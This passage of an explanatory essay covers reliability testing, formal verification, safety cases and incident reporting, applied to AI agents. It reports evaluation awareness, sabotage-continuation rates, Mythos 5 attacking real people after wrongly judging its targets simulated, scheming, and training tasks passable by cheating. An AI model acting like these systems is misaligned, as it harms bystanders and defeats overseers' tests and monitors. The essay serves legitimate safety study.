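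An assessor with good reason to trust the system before testing can predict a longer time to failure. In a simple version of the formula, prior trust counts as *b* hours of failure-free operation, and after *t* hours of testing without failure, the median time to the next failure is *b* + *t*. To reach a median of a million hours with a 1,000-hour test, the assessor must start with trust equivalent to 999,000 hours, so the test contributes a thousandth of the result.

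A development team's record could justify some of that trust, but less than one might hope. If a team's method has succeeded on all *n* previous projects, an assessor who began with no opinion of it should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of missing its target. This estimate assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two software projects are.

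Later researchers developed *conservative Bayesian inference*, which requires an assessor to state only some of their prior beliefs. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of an assessor who says only that they are 80 per cent confident the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Many sets of starting probabilities fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that relatively high prior confidence could reduce the testing a driverless vehicle needs to a feasible amount.

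A calculation shows how much this helps. An assessor is 90 per cent sure that a program contains no fault that could cause a certain accident. In the worst case, the remaining 10 per cent of the probability lies just above the highest acceptable failure rate, *p*. After *n* clean trials, the probability that the program meets its target is:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × e^(−*np*))

This reaches 95 per cent when *np* is about 0.75, so the assessor needs only a quarter of the trials that the rule of three requires. For a limit of 300 failures in a million tasks, 2,500 tests without a failure would be enough, instead of 10,000. For a limit of one failure in a billion hours, the test would still take 85,000 years. Prior evidence is therefore a good answer to the 1993 arguments when the target is modest, but not when it is as strict as aviation's.

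"95 per cent" also means different things in the two methods. In the rule of three, it means that a system worse than the bound would have failed the test at least 95 per cent of the time. In the Bayesian method, it is the probability that this particular system is good enough, and it is only as reliable as the assessor's starting opinion.

In the retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini recommended thinking more about the "probability of perfection", the chance that a program has no relevant faults. Good design practice is better evidence that a program has no such faults than that it has a particular low failure rate. A program that is 90 per cent likely to be perfect has at least a 90 per cent chance of never failing, however long it runs. This reasoning suits a short program in a reactor's shutdown system but is hard to apply to a trained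 model, whose developers expect some errors.

A company can also gather the evidence in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company limits early use and expands it as the record of safe operation grows. Few people are exposed while there is little evidence, but the early users still face a risk that nobody has measured well.

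### What the trials must have in common with real use

The rule of three assumes that the test conditions match those of real use. The water plant's owners can learn little about floods from ten thousand failure-free tests in dry weather. Computers are now cheap enough for engineers to simulate very long periods of operation, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that the main doubt is then whether the simulator and the program that checks the results are correct. For example, a simulator that leaves out sensor fouling could run for a million simulated years without showing the overdoses that fouling can cause.

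The trials must also be independent. A tester might reach 10,000 trials by running 100 scenarios 100 times each. If each scenario either always or never makes the agent fail, the tester has only 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3 failures in 100 scenarios.

*τ-bench* (Yao et al., 2024) tested AI agents repeatedly on the same simulated customer service tasks. GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed about 61 per cent of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but fewer than 25 per cent on all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard and every attempt independent, it would have completed only about 2 per cent on all eight. The failures were therefore partly random and partly concentrated in certain tasks, so the agent was much more reliable than its average on easy tasks and much less reliable on hard ones.

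*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Stephan Rabanser and colleagues, measured whether 14 models gave consistent results, coped with small changes in a task, gave warning of their own failures and avoided the most harmful mistakes. Reliability had improved only slightly even as the models became much more capable. The scores are out of date because newer models have overtaken those tested, but the method is still useful. A company that reports only an average success rate leaves out how consistent, predictable and harmful a model's failures are, which is what a safety engineer most needs to know.

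### Models that suspect a test

Unlike a relief valve, a frontier model may behave differently when it is being tested, because it can often recognize a test from the details of the task.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company. They looked for attempts to sabotage safety research and checked whether the models could tell a test from real use. In tests of newer models, AISI found no unprompted sabotage. When AISI placed models partway through a sabotage attempt, Anthropic's Mythos Preview actively continued it 7 per cent of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 3 per cent of the time, but Opus 4.7 never did. By the rule of three, if Opus 4.7 had been tested only 100 times, a score of zero would be compatible with a true rate of 3 per cent,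 the rate measured for Opus 4.6.

AI models now commonly suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If only the other 4 per cent of tests counted, 10,000 tests without a failure would be reduced to 400, and the upper bound on failures would rise from 300 to 7,500 per million tasks. That is probably too pessimistic, since a model can mention that it might be in a test and still act as it would have otherwise.

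Anthropic has looked for signs that its models act differently when they suspect they are being tested. Its investigators examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of the transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave little or no estimate of whether these choices were better or worse than they would have been without that awareness. The criticism is fair, because safety engineers need to know how much the behaviour changes.

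Earlier experiments suggest that models tend to behave better when they suspect they are being tested. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), a researcher at the testing organisation Apollo Research, reports that suppressing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding such awareness reduced it. A model that suspects a test may therefore look safer than it is.

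A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also lead to harm. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. Good behaviour in a suspected test deserves less weight, because the model may have had a reason to behave well that it will not have in use.

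### How a formal proof works

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise requirement. If the water plant's limiter uses its last ten sensor readings, and each reading can take 65,536 values, there are about 10⁴⁸ possible sequences, which is too many to test. A proof can cover all of them at once, just as a short argument shows that the sum of any two even numbers is even.

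Engineers begin with a *specification*, which states exactly what the program must do. The limiter's specification could be that whenever the latest reading is 3.8 milligrams per litre or more, the next command stops the pump. Engineers also need a *model*, a mathematical description of the program and the machine that runs it. The *proof* is a chain of logical steps showing that every behaviour the model allows satisfies the specification. A program called a *checker*, such as Lean or Isabelle, then goes through the steps and rejects the proof if any of them does not follow.

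In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini raised two doubts about proofs. People and software make mistakes in them, and a proof is about a description of the product rather than the product itself. They expected better techniques to reduce the first problem, and modern checkers have done so, but the second remains. For example, the limiter's specification refers to the sensor's reading, not the concentration in the water, so proving that the limiter meets its specification does not protect against a fouled sensor.

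NASA argued, on a page curated by Butler, that developers of life-critical systems must use formal methods, the most rigorous available, because nobody can measure a failure rate of one in a billion. That is a good reason to use them, but it is not evidence of how well they work. Butler and Finelli concluded that no experiment could compare formal verification with other methods at such low failure rates. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

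### The seL4 kernel

seL4, the core of an operating system, is one of the best-known verified programs. It keeps other programs apart and controls what each can reach. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), by Gerwin Klein and colleagues, describes how they proved that the program's 8,700 lines of C code match its specification.

Designing and writing the kernel took about two person-years. The proof took about 20, including nine spent on tools and methods that later projects could reuse. In total, the proof took roughly half a working day per line of code. Testing and early use had revealed 16 defects, and the verification revealed another 144.

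The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of hand-written assembly code were correct. Researchers later removed the need to trust the compiler for some processors by checking the compiled program directly. The assumption about hardware can fail. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in common processors that let programs read data they should not have been able to reach. A proof about software alone could not have ruled out these flaws.

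A verified kernel could strengthen the barriers around an AI agent, for example by keeping it away from the dosing pump's password.

### When AI writes the proof

AI models have made proofs much easier to write. Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs with machine-checked proofs. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, 44 per cent in Verus, a tool for the language Rust, and 27 per cent in Lean. On a related set of Dafny tasks, the success rate had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year.

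Most of these programs were far smaller than an operating-system kernel, so the results do not show how much work another seL4 would take. But models improved greatly during 2026, and writing proofs is an unusually safe job to give them. The checker accepts or rejects each step on its logic alone, so engineers do not have to trust the model that wrote the proof. A failed attempt wastes some computing time rather than months of an expert's work.

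Writing the specification is harder to delegate. A programmer who wants to sort a list might specify only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the checker will accept a proof that it does. The programmer also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input. This omission is easy to spot, but experienced engineers missed the ones behind the Mars Polar Lander and 737 MAX accidents.

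An AI model can help by drafting the specification or looking for absurd programs that would satisfy it. Someone who understands the system's purpose must still decide whether the specification captures that purpose. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining risk lies in the specification, which no proof checker can compare with what people want.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

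In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed extending formal guarantees from programs to the effects of AI on the world. In their approach, a *world model* describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof or other checkable evidence that the AI meets the specification in that world model. The guarantee can be probabilistic, such as a limit on the yearly chance of harm.

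In the water plant, the world model would describe the flow, the chemistry and the ways a sensor can foul. The specification would limit the concentration that reaches customers. The verifier would have to show that every dose the agent can command keeps the concentration within that limit, or block the doses that would not. Such a proof would be much stronger evidence than 10,000 passed tests, because it would cover rare combinations of conditions that no tester had thought to try.

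In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that such guarantees will not be available for the most serious threats. A proof is about symbols, and nobody has a sufficiently complete and accurate model of a human body or a society, or the detailed measurements needed to apply one. Supporters can answer that a world model may include uncertainty and err on the side of caution. Whether the guarantees are achievable therefore depends on how much of the world the model has to describe. The proposal is realistic for pipes and pumps, which engineers understand well enough to model. It is less realistic for an agent that writes to millions of people, because the world model would have to predict how they respond, and allowing for everything they might do could mean forbidding the agent from writing at all.

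Proving properties of a trained network directly is also difficult. In *Reluplex*, Guy Katz and colleagues (2017) did this for networks designed to avoid aircraft collisions, but each network had only 300 artificial neurons. Frontier models are far larger, and "harmful advice" is harder to define precisely than a collision course.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas. No such guarantee yet covers frontier models in general. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) wrote in December, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that developers still cannot guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. For now, the proposal is most promising for narrow systems and for the software barriers around general ones.

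### Looking inside the model

*Interpretability* researchers study the numbers a model computes internally to work out what they represent. For many years, the team at Anthropic aimed to explain a model's whole mechanism. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has shifted towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

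Anthropic made the change partly because a model's written reasoning reveals less than it used to. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so someone who reads only the text may miss the important step. Lindsey's team also uses interpretability to investigate incidents, whose causes often depend on what the model represented internally when it acted.

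For a safety engineer, these tools are most useful for checking the assumption that a model behaves the same in tests as in use. Investigators can look for internal signs that the model has recognised a test, even if its output never mentions one. They can also suppress those signs, run the test again and compare the results. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside testers need access to a model's internals for this reason, and that without it governments may soon be unable to verify strong claims about safety.

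The evidence from such tools is still limited. A detector might catch 70 per cent of the models that hide a certain dangerous tendency, with no false alarms. If an assessor starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that a model has the tendency and the detector finds nothing, the suspicion should fall to about 3 per cent, which is a worthwhile improvement but still far from one in a billion. The 70 per cent figure is also uncertain, because researchers usually have to measure it on models in which they planted the tendency, and one that arose naturally may look different inside the model. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these methods, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

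## The safety case: arguing that a system is safe enough

Hazard analyses, failure rates, test records and proofs each cover part of a system, and somebody has to decide whether together they justify switching it on. A safety case sets out the reasoning behind that decision so that others can check it for mistakes. The *claim* is what the owner wants others to accept, and the *context* is the setting and use it applies to. The *evidence* is the test results, calculations and records. The *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim, and the *assumptions* are statements the argument relies on without supporting them.

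People leave out the argument more often than any other part of a safety case. Passed tests do not make a safety case unless someone also explains why those tests are enough.

Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. Rectangles hold claims, which GSN calls *goals*. Parallelograms hold *strategies*, which are ways of splitting a goal into smaller ones. Circles hold *solutions*, GSN's name for evidence. Context goes in rounded boxes and assumptions in ovals, and a small diamond marks a goal that still lacks support. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN. The paper stresses that a solution must refer to data or results, not make a further claim. For example, a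 circle can hold the limiter's test log but not the statement "The limiter is reliable".

### A safety case for the water plant

Suppose the water plant's owners have given the limiter its own sensor, of a different type from the main one. They want to show that customers will receive overdosed water no more than once in 5,000 years. Written as a table, their case might look like this:

| Label | Element | Content |
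|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal | Overdosed water reaches customers no more than 0.0002 times a year |
| C1 | Context | This plant, with its present pump and agent and chemical of normal strength |
| S1 | Strategy | Consider the two ways an overdose can start: the agent makes a mistake, or the main sensor reads low |
| G2 | Goal | The agent's mistakes cause no more than 0.000095 overdoses a year |
| Sn1 | Solution | Test logs for the agent and the limiter, and records of operator drills |
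| G3 | Goal | Low readings cause no more than 0.00005 overdoses a year |
| Sn2 | Solution | Results of fouling trials on both sensors, and the limiter's test log |
| A1 | Assumption | Nothing makes both sensors read low at the same time |

The figures in G2 and G3 add up to 0.000145, which is within the target. A reviewer should question the estimate for the agent, but if the agent made twice as many mistakes as the owners expect, the total would be 0.00024, just above the target.

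The reviewer should challenge A1 first. One technician calibrates both sensors every month with the same bottle of reference solution, and a wrong solution would make both read low. The target allows only 0.000055 more overdoses a year, or one in about 18,000 years. The owners are therefore assuming that the technician could do more than 200,000 monthly calibrations without making this mistake. If the mistake happened even once in 500 years, the total overdose rate would be more than ten times the target.

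The case would still be wrong even if every test log in the table were accurate. The owners could use different technicians and suppliers for the two sensors, and then turn A1 into a goal supported by its own evidence.

Small doubts also add up. When a case needs five claims to be true and a reviewer is 95 per cent sure of each, the chance that all five are true is only about 77 per cent, assuming the doubts are independent.

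### From reactors to oil platforms

Feakins and colleagues trace the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, the year of the Nuclear Installations Act. The approach suited reactors because the licence holder knew far more about each design than any official could. A regulator can write detailed rules, such as how thick a wall must be, and send inspectors to check them, or it can set a goal and make the operator show how the plant meets it. Detailed rules are cheaper to follow and easier to enforce, but they go out of date as designs change, and an operator can obey all of them and still overlook a danger they don't cover.

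Workers on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British North Sea, had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and closed the opening with a metal plate that was not leak-tight. On the evening of 6 July 1988 another pump stopped, and the night shift started the first one, not knowing that its valve was missing. Gas condensate leaked out and exploded. The fire spread to the pipelines, and 167 people died.

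The night shift should have learned about the valve through the platform's permit system, but staff had not been following it properly, and government inspectors who visited the month before had not noticed. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, concluded in 1990 that the inspections had been too superficial to test the platform's safety, and that too many regulations imposed solutions instead of setting objectives. He recommended that every operator submit a safety case covering its major hazards, its management of safety and a refuge where the crew could survive a fire. The inquiry also led the government to move offshore safety from the Department of Energy to HSE. Under regulations made in 1992, nobody may operate an offshore installation unless the regulator has accepted its safety case.

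### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft (serial number XV230) caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air. It exploded before the crew could land, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot air duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had prepared a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005.

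Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. The duct and the fuel system had been dangerously close together for decades, and the safety case was meant to find such hazards. But the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", and according to Haddon-Cave did not make this clear when it handed over the work. Neither the ministry's project team nor QinetiQ, the company hired as independent adviser, checked the work properly, yet QinetiQ supported the sign-off. Haddon-Cave also blamed years of cuts and reorganisation at the ministry, which had drawn attention away from safety.

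Safety engineers call such a document *paper safety*. Haddon-Cave wanted shorter safety cases, written by the people who operate the equipment rather than by outside consultants. He also proposed renaming them "risk cases" so that writers would look for danger instead of trying to confirm safety. Feakins and colleagues note that the ministry considered and rejected risk cases.

### Whether safety cases prevent accidents

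Nobody has shown convincingly that safety cases reduce accidents. Most practitioners believe they do, and serious gas leaks on British offshore platforms fell substantially after the mid-1990s. But operators also changed their equipment and the industry ran campaigns against leaks, so it is hard to say how much of the fall safety cases caused.

The absence of another Piper Alpha is weak evidence too. Britain had one platform disaster on that scale in about 25 years of offshore production before the 1992 regulations, and none in the 30 years after. If the underlying rate had stayed at one in 25 years, there would still have been a 30 per cent chance of no such disaster in that later period.

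Comparisons between industries don't settle the question either. Civil aviation achieved a very low accident rate mainly through detailed certification rules. In 2011 Leveson warned that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that supports their argument, and suggested that they try to show that the system is unsafe instead. The Nimrod case supports this warning, although a single failure is little evidence of how often safety cases work. A safety case will probably help if the people writing it are willing to change the design, and do little if they have already decided to go ahead.

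### The first proposals for AI

In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed that AI developers write safety cases, and described four kinds of argument:

- Inability: the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- Control: the model might be able to cause one, but the safeguards around it would stop it.
- Trustworthiness: the model could cause one despite the safeguards, but it will not try.
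- Deference: AI advisers that have proved credible judge that the system is safe.

The same year, Marie Buhl and colleagues described how companies and governments could use safety cases to decide whether to release a model. Buhl, Korbak and colleagues at AISI then worked out an inability argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). Feakins and colleagues later criticised this template for attaching evidence to the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without an argument to connect the two.

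Inability arguments are the easiest to test, but they stop working as models become more capable. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that by August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. A developer cannot argue that such a model is unable to attack anyone, so it has to rely on control or trustworthiness, for which the evidence is weaker. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and receives scores) on the latest models it intended to release for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it looked for more evidence of alignment.

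### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, sets out early guidelines that call for structured safety documentation before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI treats full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

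卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the guidelines in more detail. The documentation must cover three subjects:

- Alignment training: staff and AI agents look for faulty practice tasks that a model could score well on by cheating. They also track whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test.
- Containment: security staff repeatedly attack the research environment to find weaknesses, and the company keeps records of the agents' activity that nobody can alter.
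- Monitoring: the monitors must catch known kinds of misbehaviour. If staff do not respond to a high-priority alert in time, the training run pauses automatically.

When the documentation is ready, another member of the team writes a "dissent report", looking for weaknesses in the argument and separately estimating the risk, and the training team must reply. The documentation then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. OpenAI must also have a plan to pause every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the argument. It was still putting these measures into practice when it published them.

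The dissent report is a good idea because it gives someone the job of arguing the other side. It is close to the risk case that Haddon-Cave proposed. The guidelines would be stronger if they specified how much risk is acceptable. *openai has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that companies' frameworks contain many thresholds for when to act but almost none for when it is safe to resume. Companies usually write that they will reduce risk "to an acceptable level" without specifying that level. HSE, by contrast, publishes numerical limits that an outsider can compare with a plant's figures.

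### Whether AI safety cases come too late

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the practice. In older industries, engineers start the case at the beginning of development and keep it up to date until they scrap the system. Most proposals for AI concern only the decision to release a finished model. Developers test the model, fail to find a serious problem and conclude that it is safe. Aircraft engineers also run tests, such as checking whether an engine survives a bird strike, but they consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its design.

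Feakins and colleagues sketch an alternative in GSN. Its top goal is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They divide this goal between two dangers: the model may only pretend to share its developers' aims, or it may help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each danger, the case must show what the developer did during development, at release and afterwards. For weapons, this could begin with removing dangerous material from the model's training text.

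Clymer and colleagues deliberately focused on release, but said their framework could also apply to decisions about whether to continue training. OpenAI's guidelines go further, because they apply before a model is finished and require a plan for problems that come up later. This answers part of the criticism. However, models usually learn from a huge collection of text before reinforcement learning begins, so a review that starts with reinforcement learning comes too late to influence what that text included.

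An aircraft engineer can calculate how a thicker wing spar will affect the wing's strength, so a record of good design decisions is strong evidence of safety. AI developers often can't predict how a training decision will change a model's behaviour, so they have to test the result. Feakins and colleagues are right that developers should record and justify their early decisions, but the record will be weaker evidence of safety than it would be for an aircraft.

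Long, a PhD student in the same research community at York, argues in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026) that applying safety cases to advanced AI quickly runs into unsolved scientific problems about what an agent is. A safety case must list the conditions in which the system will operate. A driverless-car company can limit its cars to certain roads and weather, but a general-purpose model has no such obvious limits. Engineers also usually assess intended use and leave out deliberate attacks.

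### Whether companies can make the argument at all

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt predicted that companies would probably fail to make high-assurance safety cases for the models that need them most, those that outperform top human experts. Such a case would have to establish that the total risk of existential catastrophe over a company's lifetime is below 0.25 per cent. Greenblatt put companies' chance of success below 20 per cent if they built such AI within four years.

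One reason is security. A company would have to protect its models against the best hackers of the most powerful governments, and Greenblatt doubted that any could do so in time. The other is *scheming*, in which a model hides its real aims until it can act on them. Even with unusually favourable evidence, Greenblatt expected about a 3 per cent chance that a model was scheming to remain. Other safeguards would then have to cut the risk about twelvefold. Greenblatt saw perhaps a 40 per cent chance that isolation and monitoring could not provide even a tenfold cut without placing an unacceptable burden on the company.

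Clymer agrees that companies will not be able to give high assurance against extinction from vastly superhuman AI for at least five years, but thinks they could become more than 90 per cent confident. Developers would start with a model they have good reason to trust, use it to help build and check a more capable one, and repeat the process. Each step must be extremely reliable, because ten steps that are each 99 per cent reliable are only about 90 per cent reliable overall. Clymer and Greenblatt disagree less than it seems, since 90 per cent confidence still leaves a risk 40 times as high as Greenblatt's limit.

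Greenblatt also thinks that writing a safety case is bad for researchers' judgement because it has them argue that a model is safe. Greenblatt would prefer them to collect evidence about the risk, whichever way it points. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves collecting such evidence throughout development, and that Greenblatt is describing paper safety. In Clymer's experience, working on safety cases made it easier to notice certain dangers, such as a fault too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear among millions of users.

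Greenblatt's worry is well founded, given what happened with the Nimrod. Feakins and colleagues reply by describing how the method should work, but the Nimrod's safety case was supposed to work that way too. A dissent report helps only if its author is free to say that the run should stop. In the near term, Clymer also prefers "risk reports", in which companies describe the dangers they have found without having to convince anyone that a model is safe.

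The newest criticism concerns a proposal to use safety cases to control the speed of AI development. A company that could not convince outside auditors that a model was safe would have to halt development until it had dealt with their concerns. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that a model can create danger before its release, since thieves could steal it or the methods used to build it. Westover adds that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. As a result, Westover predicts, the arguments will be complicated and disputed, the pressure to continue will be strong, and companies will carry on much as before, but with their safety cases approved. Westover would rather restrict the use of AI in AI research while scientists develop better ways to assess risk.

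The first objection applies to safety cases that cover only release, and a safety case for training could include theft. The second is harder to answer. A rule that demands a compelling case would, if strictly applied, stop any dangerous model for which nobody could make one. Westover expects reviewers to approve such models anyway, so the rule's effect depends heavily on who the reviewers are and whether they can refuse.

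### Who checks the argument

Internal reviewers know the system best and can see everything, but they work for the company that wants to proceed. At OpenAI, the leaders with a veto are also responsible for the company's progress. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had helped write AISI's 2024 template, and another, Jasmine Wang, had co-led the company's safety case programme. In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly and work with outside experts. The letter gives only their side of the dispute. If they are right, this fear would weaken the dissent reports in particular, because employees write them.

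Outside auditors are more independent than a developer's own staff but have less access to information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit as one in which a third party with deep access to non-public information rigorously checks a developer's safety and security claims. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks that would work even if someone were trying to deceive the auditors. Even the best outside assessments of AI so far lack standard features of audits in other industries, such as extensive use of non-public information.

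OpenAI's pilot programme shows how hard it can be for outside evaluators to get access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised them "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the pilot seemed much more restrictive. Six people from Apollo Research were due to spend four months inside the company. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained in December that OpenAI had limited the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. If Meinke is right, the evaluators could find faults in that part but could not judge a safety case for the whole model.

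Regulators can compel a company to answer if the law lets them. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose what they do. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, supports this approach because companies hold much of the expertise and the government needs evidence before it writes stricter rules. But the state also has to be able to check what companies disclose, and the report concludes that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation is more critical. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that without a robust requirement for outside verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

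Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. A yearly audit is a big improvement on none, but OpenAI and its competitors can release several models in a year, so auditors may often be examining decisions that a company has already acted on.

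British regulators have reviewed safety cases for decades, but Britain does not yet require them from AI developers. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute wants to help the industry develop good practice that could later inform formal standards, not to impose requirements. AISI has no power over AI models comparable to HSE's power to keep an oil platform shut by refusing to accept its safety case.

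## Running the system and learning from incidents

A safety case describes a system as it was at the time of writing. After launch, parts wear, staff find shortcuts and suppliers change their products, so safety engineers keep checking whether the case's assumptions still hold.

The water plant's owners assumed that the chemical would arrive at its normal strength and that the two sensors would never both read low. Operators can check these assumptions by testing each delivery and sending water samples to a laboratory. They would learn little by waiting for accidents, because the owners expect only about one dangerous command from the agent in ten years. If that rate doubled, they might not notice for decades. The best events to monitor are frequent, harmless ones that share causes with the accident. For example, if the two sensors normally disagreed noticeably 50 times a year and that rate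 doubled, operators would see about 25 disagreements in three months instead of 12 or 13. If the rate had not changed, they would see that many in fewer than one in 500 such periods.

### Controlling changes

On 1 June 1974 a chemical works at Flixborough in England exploded, killing 28 people. Two months earlier, staff had removed a cracked reactor and connected the reactors on either side with a temporary pipe. Their only drawing was a chalk sketch on the workshop floor, and nobody had calculated whether the pipe could withstand the forces on it. The official inquiry concluded that the pipe had ruptured.

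*Change control* means a qualified person examines every modification, even a temporary one, before anyone makes it. Staff then update the drawings, the training and the safety case. Replacing the water plant's agent with a newer model is a major change even if the new model scores better, because the test logs in the safety case come from the old one.

AI developers change their training systems constantly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by that spring the company was producing practice tasks for its models faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to these tasks for about a month. Staff found faults in more than 10 per cent of the tasks, such as letting a model pass by cheating, and every repaired task needed a new certificate before it could be used again. The freeze was sensible, but it seems to have come late, given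 how many tasks were faulty.

### How aviation learns from near misses

In December 1974 an airliner descending towards Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same ridge. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at other airlines.

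The FAA set up a confidential reporting system, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the system in 1976. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually avoids a penalty, though the protection does not cover accidents or crimes. The system receives about 100,000 reports a year and has collected more than two million.

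When an accident happens, an independent body investigates. In the United States, this is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Manufacturers and airlines contribute experts, but the board decides what to examine, can demand evidence, and writes the conclusions. Its purpose is to prevent another accident, not to assign legal blame. It cannot order changes, but the FAA must reply to its recommendations.

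Flying has become far safer. Arnold Barnett of MIT and a colleague calculated that a passenger boarding a commercial flight in 1968–1977 had about a 1 in 350,000 chance of dying, compared with 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Reporting and investigation account for only part of this 39-fold improvement, because engines, navigation and training improved too.

Collecting reports also achieves little if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, and 67 people died. The NTSB then searched existing records from October 2021 to December 2024 and found 15,214 occasions near the airport when a helicopter and a commercial aircraft had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other.

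### The decision to launch *Challenger*

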